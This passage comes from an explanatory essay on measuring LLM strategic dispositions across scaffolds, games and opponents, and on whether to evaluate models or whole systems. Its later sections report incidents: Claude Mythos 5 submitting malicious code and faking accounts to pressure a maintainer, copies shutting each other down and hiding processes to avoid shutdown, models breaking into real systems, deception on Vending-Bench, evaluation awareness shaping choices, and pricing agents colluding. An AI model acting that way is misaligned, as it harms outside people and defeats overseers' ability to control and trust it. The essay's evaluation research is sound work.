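where V(res) now includes all the more complicated interactions. Suppose that V(M) = 0.020, V(MG) = 0.020, V(MA) = 0.030, V(MO) = 0.010 and V(res) = 0.040.

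| Games | Scaffolds | Opponents | Combinations per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 0.57 |

In this example, researchers achieve more with 12 combinations if they vary all three conditions than if they vary only the scaffold. Repeating each combination many times would reduce only the part of V(res) that is due to chance.

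Researchers can hold some conditions fixed instead of averaging over all of them. If the claim is only about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they can treat the game as fixed, and any tendency specific to that game counts as signal. This usually raises the coefficient, but the claim no longer covers other games. Fixing the game is often the better choice, because an average over one-round and repeated games would obscure the difference between a reciprocal player and an unconditional cooperator.

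Self-play doesn't fit this formula, so researchers who use it need scripted opponents or a fixed set of other systems.

### Which scaffolds belong in the sample?

The calculations assume that the tested scaffolds are a random sample of those the claim covers. No list of all scaffolds exists, so researchers have to define the group, for example as "scaffolds that show at least the previous round and add no persona", and choose a varied sample from it. A scaffold that hides every past move doesn't belong in that group, though it would belong in a study of how models behave with and without memory.

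Scaffolds from different developers provide better evidence than the same number of small variations on one design. Twelve scaffolds that share a prompt and differ only in layout may agree closely with each other but disagree with a scaffold built by someone else. Scaffolds from different developers also have biases, however. In Hardy and colleagues' data, each benchmark compared a general-purpose scaffold with one or two others, usually designed for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark.

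The sample should also vary in how many decisions the scaffold makes for the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of scaffold help on a data-processing task with simulated faults. It reports that all the models looked alike when the scaffold handled every critical step. Differences appeared when the models did everything themselves, but weak models could then fail on a mechanical step even if their decisions were sound. In a game, a scaffold that takes each move from an equilibrium solver would likewise hide any difference in disposition, while a very bare one might make a confused player look generous.

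### The same scaffold for every model, or a tuned one for each?

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should compare models in one identical scaffold with numbered versions, and should not compare scores from different versions. It likens this setup to a wind tunnel, where engineers keep the air speed and temperature constant so that only the shape of the wing varies. It also rejects commercial agents such as Claude Code as a neutral test, because developers tune them for their own models and another company's model might do badly simply because the scaffold doesn't suit it.

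Using the same scaffold for every model removes many accidental differences. For example, if a model writes a tool request with a misplaced comma, one scaffold may reject it and another may correct it. But a shared scaffold can still favour one model, and a study with a single scaffold can't reveal this. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept either one fixed scaffold, with a ranking that applies only to that scaffold, or a design that tests every model in several scaffolds.

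When testing ability, researchers often tune a scaffold for each model to find the best score it can reach. A disposition has no best score, so if researchers adjusted each scaffold until the model cooperated, they would be measuring their own success at encouraging cooperation. They could instead tune each scaffold until the model makes valid moves and correctly answers questions about the payoffs, then leave it unchanged while measuring cooperation. Every model should receive about the same amount of tuning.

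Bias can also enter without deliberate tuning. Gringras discloses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study, was the main model used to build the testing software. The loss from map-reduce remained when Gringras left Opus out, but a different team building the software with another model could provide a stronger check.

### What a study should disclose

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) write that when two papers report different results for the same model on the same benchmark, often neither gives enough detail to explain why. Readers of game studies will recognize this problem. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began scoring papers on whether they specify details such as the scaffold, the sampling settings and the cost.

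These details can affect conclusions about safety as well as rankings. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary tests by OpenAI of a model's propensity to compromise computer systems outside its assigned task. The measured propensity could fall by more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with its product's scaffold and system prompt. This result comes from one evaluation and isn't a general estimate of how much safer a product scaffold is, but reporting either figure without specifying the scaffold would be misleading.

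*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes dividing an agent's performance into contributions from the model, the scaffold and the world, meaning the environment and the information available in it. Its reporting template has four headings: identity, policy, budget and trace. The proposal concerns claims that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, but it could be adapted to games. The world would then include the payoffs, the opponents and the rule for ending the game. A report could list the model and scaffold versions under identity, the prompts and rules for choosing a move under policy, the limits on calls and text under budget, and the full record of play under trace.

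Disclosure lets others repeat a study and see which conditions its result covers. It doesn't show that the result holds in other conditions, so a paper could publish its entire scaffold and still draw too broad a conclusion.

The Social Simulation Audit Card, from Ye and colleagues, deals with this second problem. Researchers state their claim, list the features that might affect it, and decide in advance which ones to vary and what result would preserve the claim. They then report the effects and limit the claim to the conditions in which it held. They must decide whether each feature is relevant to the claim. If they claim that a model reciprocates, how much history it can see is relevant, but whether its persona is written in prose or bullets is not.

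The possible verdicts on a claim are robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive. A claim is scope-limited if it depends on a relevant feature of the scaffold, and implementation-sensitive if it depends on an irrelevant one. The claim "GPT-5.2 cooperates with copies of itself in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma" would be implementation-sensitive, because it depends on the persona layout.

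Ye and colleagues advise researchers who can't test every feature to start with those most closely connected to the claim. For strategic claims, they recommend testing persona format and the wording of the game before the way the history is represented. That lower priority applies to how a scaffold displays the history, not to how many rounds it shows.

### Deciding before seeing the results

A researcher who tries several scaffolds and reports only one can produce almost any ranking. Suppose models A and B cooperate equally often on average, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 24 points across scaffolds, as in the earlier example. Model A will lead by more than 24 points in about one scaffold in six. A researcher who tries ten scaffolds has about an 82% chance of finding at least one like this.

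Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, makes this kind of selection visible. Gringras, who preregistered the main study, writes that the practice is almost unknown in AI safety evaluation. The plan listed 29 choices that could have affected the results, including scoring. Detecting refusals with keywords instead of a language model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Games involve similar choices, such as whether to count an unreadable reply as a defection, repeat the request or discard the game.

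Researchers can change a plan for good reasons, as long as they report the change publicly. Gringras added the sycophancy test after realising that the original questions didn't measure a safety property, and reported the change. Hung recorded the hypotheses and analysis rules in the study's own code repository, and acknowledges that this is weaker than registering them with an independent organisation.

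### A checklist and three versions of a claim

A study that draws conclusions about a model's strategic disposition should report at least the following:

- the exact model version, the dates of the tests, and the temperature and reasoning-effort settings
- the complete scaffold, including every prompt, the history length, the tools and the treatment of invalid replies
- the payoffs, the rule for ending the game and the opponents, including whether their scaffold changed as well
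- the group of scaffolds that the claim covers, how the researchers chose their sample, and any tuning for particular models
- results for every pairing of model and scaffold, with the number of independent games
- the size of the model-by-scaffold interaction and the number of ranking reversals, with their uncertainty
- checks that the models understood the game
- which decisions the researchers made in advance and which they changed later

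Suppose a study runs 1,000 games in one scaffold and concludes that "model A is more cooperative than model B". The table gives three more careful versions of that conclusion, with invented figures.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "With the full history visible, A cooperated in 80% of decisions against tit-for-tat and B in 60%." | Enough independent games in this scaffold |
| "A cooperates more than B in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when it can see at least the previous round." | A varied sample of scaffolds and opponents that meet this condition, in which A leads on average by more than the uncertainty |
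| "A tends to cooperate more than B in social dilemmas." | Samples of scaffolds, games and opponents, and a further test in scaffolds that the researchers chose in advance and had not used before |

The 1,000 games support only the first version.

### Is this too expensive?

Testing every feature of a scaffold in every model is impossible, and small research groups can't afford to test even a large share of them. Ye and colleagues respond that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. A study that only looks for ideas worth exploring needs less testing than one that explains why cooperation occurs, and advice on public policy needs the most. Groups with little money can make the claims that need less testing.

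In many cases, researchers can improve the design without adding runs. In the first invented example, 50 runs per model gave a coefficient of 0.39 with one scaffold and 0.72 when divided among five. Affonso collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models with one thin scaffold. Dividing that number equally among 20 scaffolds would leave more than 1,600 decisions for each pairing of model and scaffold. That sample would be modest once divided among games and opponents as well, but it would give much better evidence of whether the ranking depends on the scaffold.

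Hardy and colleagues estimate a saving of this kind for agent benchmarks. Running all the tasks in their nine benchmarks costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a projected coefficient of about 0.71. This saving comes from spreading tasks across benchmarks, and no equivalent estimate exists yet for scaffolds in games.

Extra scaffolds do take work to write and check, which the number of runs doesn't reflect. Ye and colleagues propose shared libraries of variations that many research groups could use. Researchers could start by running each other's published scaffolds with their own models. Even two or three scaffolds from independent teams could show that a ranking doesn't carry over, although showing that it holds in general would take more.

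## Should the model or the scaffolded system be evaluated?

Researchers can often rank scaffolded systems more reliably than models, but which of the two someone needs to know about depends on the decision they have to make.

### The case for the system

A supplier that negotiates with a company's purchasing agent receives offers from the whole scaffolded system, not from the model alone. The same model with a different prompt or memory might make different offers, so the supplier's best reply depends on the system's policy. The company that deploys the agent also chose its instructions, tools and memory, and has to answer for the agent's behaviour whichever part caused it.

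Systems built on the same model can differ in ways that a success rate doesn't show. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three coding scaffolds (OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands) on the same 50 tasks. For each model, success rates differed between scaffolds by at most eight percentage points, which could be chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, and OpenHands accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of its 100 runs, while the other two never did. Someone using OpenHands would therefore need to check its work more carefully, whichever of the two models it ran on.

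The 40-fold difference is probably an overestimate. With one model, Goose's total is roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A scaffold normally resends its instructions and the growing history with every call, so 750 is implausibly low. Goose reports its tokens differently, and its total may leave out the repeated text. OpenCode and OpenHands, which count tokens the same way, differ by less than a factor of two.

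*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger differences in accuracy. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap from 28 points to 14, so its true size depends on how many of them would have succeeded. The simple loop also had different tools, so the structure of the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only four to six points across the scaffolds.

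For a buyer, the cause of the gap matters less than which combination of model and scaffold works. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most accurate and cheapest answers to the harder questions in a scaffold that wrote a plan before acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst in that scaffold on the easier questions, with 22.6% correct. A buyer who chose the best-known model and the best-known scaffold separately could end up with a poor system.

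Both studies measured ability on tasks without other players. They show that cost and accuracy depend on the combination of model and scaffold, but they did not test whether systems differ as much in how they treat others.

### When choosing the prompt is the strategic move

Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, describes games in which the players choose prompts instead of actions. A fixed language model turns each prompt into a probability for every action. If players A and D choose the prompts *x* and *y*, A's expected payoff is

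*U*_A(*x*, *y*) = E[*u*_A(*a*, *d*)],

where *a* and *d* are the actions that the models then produce. A pair of prompts (*x*\*, *y*\*) is an equilibrium if

*U*_A(*x*\*, *y*\*) ≥ *U*_A(*x*, *y*\*) for every prompt *x* available to A,

and the same is true for D. If the number of prompts is finite, at least one equilibrium exists, though the players may have to choose their prompts at random.

Suppose two companies use the same model in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model cooperates 90% of the time with a "fair" prompt and 20% of the time with a "tough" one. These invented rates give a company the following average payoffs:

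| | Other company: fair | Other company: tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair** | 2.89 | 0.72 |
| **Tough** | 4.22 | 1.56 |

Each company earns more with the tough prompt whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn 1.56, although they could have earned 2.89 each with the fair prompt. The companies made the strategic choice when they wrote the prompts, so they are partly the players. A researcher who observed their agents would measure a cooperation rate of 20% and might call the model uncooperative. The agents' behaviour also isn't equilibrium play in the ordinary sense, because constant defection, which neither prompt produces, would earn more.

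The weights still matter because they limit what a prompt can achieve. If both companies used a second model that cooperates 60% of the time with the tough prompt, they would still choose that prompt but would earn 2.44 each. Neither would want to be the only one using this model, since it would average only 1.08 against a rival that cooperates 20% of the time. In a competitive market, the lowest cooperation rate that a prompt can produce may matter more than a model's average rate.

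Zhu's framework is theoretical. Real deployers don't know how a model will respond to every prompt they could write, and they also choose its memory and tools.

### The case for the model

Developers usually train weights and decide whether to release them before most of the products that will use them exist. A harmful tendency in the weights could appear in many of those products, and retraining the model could correct it in all of them. Testing every system instead is not feasible. With 20 models and 50 scaffolds, there would be 1,000 systems to test, and updating one scaffold would make 20 of the results outdated.

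Developers already infer a system's behaviour from its underlying model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In its June 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and concluded that levels in Fable 5 would be similar because the model was the same.

This inference is reasonable when two systems differ little, but safeguards can change a system more than they seem to. According to Digital Applied (2026), a summary of the system card, Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench runs, and the system then switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which finished those runs.

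A defender of system evaluation can also reply that a "model score" from one scaffold is a system score. For example, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a step back from Opus 4.8 towards the deceptive behaviour of earlier Claude models. Vending-Bench is a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, so the comparison covers only the models' behaviour in that set-up.

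Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about coding. On a Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8% across nine scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude Code came last of the nine, although with an earlier Opus model it beat a standard scaffold on another coding test. The leaderboard entries come from different organisations rather than a controlled experiment, and the researchers work for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents.

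The reply is correct, but researchers can still evaluate a model by testing several systems that share it and looking for what those systems have in common.

### Evaluation for developers and for their customers

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) distinguishes two purposes of evaluation. Researchers and developers use model evaluation to learn which changes to training or architecture improve accuracy, while product builders use downstream evaluation to choose an AI system. A benchmark designed for model evaluation can mislead product builders, for example by using the number of weights as a stand-in for cost when they need the price in dollars.

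The same distinction applies to strategic behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether a new round of training made a model more exploitative should run the old and new weights in the same scaffolds against the same opponents. A company choosing a negotiating agent should test the complete product, using its own instructions, against the kind of suppliers it expects to meet.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

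The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the Act's safety rules. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

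The Code's safety chapter applies to models and explicitly not to systems, but signatories have to consider the software that others may build a model into, as far as they can foresee it. It also counts versions of a model with different tools as versions of the same model, so one "model" in the Code can cover several systems.

Signatories must test a model with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those in its expected products and to those that people who want to misuse it could build. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must include the system prompt, the methods used to bring out the model's behaviour and their assumptions about how others will use the model. Signatories that run their own products must also monitor the model inside them.

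The Code covers strategic dispositions. Its list of propensities that could create risk includes "colluding" with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. But signatories must base their risk levels on capabilities, and may add propensities.

The testing requirements also fit capabilities better than dispositions. The Code calls for methods that reveal the full range of what a model can do and tends to do. The top of that range is usually the important result for a capability, but for collusion it shows what someone could get a model to do, not how often the model would collude in an ordinary product. A signatory could report these two results separately, since the Code requires tests for both misuse and expected use, but it doesn't specify how many scaffolds are enough for either kind of test.

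Outside assessments also focus on capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with the Code's standard, but it covers dangerous capabilities rather than propensities.

### What developers report

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes distinguish the model from the product around it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about teams that used Mythos 5.2 in a biological risk test. Anthropic attributed some of the teams' problems to "specific product surfaces and tool use", not necessarily to the model's ability.

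Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment as separate claims, a distinction much like the one between a general tendency and a conditional profile. Tests in a few scaffolds could provide good evidence against pervasive misalignment and still miss the context-dependent kind.

The test itself is a circumstance that developers can't easily remove. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence a substantive choice. cheema points out that the system card gives little indication of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, the audit's results are difficult to apply to a deployed system,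 even one with the same weights.

### Matching the unit to the decision

| Decision | What to test | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which product to buy | The complete systems on offer, with the buyer's own instructions, likely opponents and costs | A model ranking from someone else's scaffold |
| Whether to release weights | The model in a wide range of scaffolds, including some designed to bring out harm | An average that hides one harmful combination |
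| What rules to set for a market of agents | Mixed groups of systems that respond to one another | Tests of each system alone or only against its own copies |
| What caused an incident | The exact system involved, then versions with one part changed | A fresh test of the model with a bare prompt |

The second decision is hardest when a developer publishes the model's weights, because other people can then add any scaffold and the developer can't withdraw the model if one proves harmful. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model and block some uses, so it can rely more on tests of expected products.

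Rules for a market may have to cover both models and scaffolds. Forbidding companies from instructing their agents to collude would not be enough, because Fish and colleagues' pricing agents charged more than the competitive price after being told only to seek long-run profit. Regulators would need to look at the prices that groups of systems produce as well as their prompts. They might also set a minimum standard for models, since neither company in the earlier example would adopt the more cooperative model on its own.

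### Explaining an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code.

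Both the set-up and the model contributed to the unsanctioned actions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, and it acknowledged that its configurations had enabled the behaviour to some degree. But models behaved differently in the same challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI found such actions in ten of 122 runs across all models. If the 122 runs include those 43, the other models took such actions in one of 79 runs.

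Dividing the blame into percentages would be a mistake, because either of two changes would have prevented most of the incident. Without internet access, none of the ten runs could have affected outsiders. If the other models' rate of one in 79 had applied to Mythos 5's runs, nearly all nine of its cases would have disappeared. Shares of blame based on these effects would add up to well over 100%.

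Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI followed up by recreating the challenge in simulation with Mythos 5 and other models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they report that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A questionnaire would have recorded the reassuring answer but not the attack. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in models from other developers, so the behaviour was not unique to Mythos 5.

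A scaffold can also create a conflict by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, describes copies of Mythos 5 solving mathematics problems. A fault sometimes made them share files and a limit on model usage. Many copies then shut down the others and disguised their own processes to avoid being shut down. Giving each copy its own directory and allowance would remove the reason for the conflict. Testing whether the model tends to respond to competition this way would require other scaffolds in which copies must share a scarce resource.

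An incident in one system can still be evidence about the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real computer systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet. That same month, in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

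### Where does a system end?

Researchers have to decide what belongs to a system before they can evaluate it. Gorinova and colleagues distinguish an "agent harness", which works on a single task, from a "system harness", which assigns tasks to several agents and checks their results. In their own software, separate agents divide up a project, write the code and review it. Testing only the agent that writes the code may reveal little about what the agents would produce together.

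Tools raise a similar difficulty. A negotiating agent may rely on a search engine or price database that another company runs and can change without notice. The agent's behaviour could then change even if its deployer changed nothing.

Instructions from the principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, are also hard to classify as part of the evaluated system or as input to it. A company might write a standing prompt asking for honest dealing, and a customer might add "get the lowest price, whatever it takes". In an LLM-Nash game, that customer would be choosing part of the strategy.

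Stored memory changes the scaffolded system over time. An agent with six months of notes about suppliers who broke their promises might negotiate quite differently from the one its developer tested, even though the weights and code are the same.

One practical approach is to count whatever the person responsible can hold fixed as part of the system. For the company's purchasing agent, the model version, standing prompt and memory rules would be part of the system. Customers' instructions, outside data and the contents of the memory would be conditions to vary in testing. The company could test the agent with demanding and relaxed customers, and with an empty memory and with one holding several months of notes.
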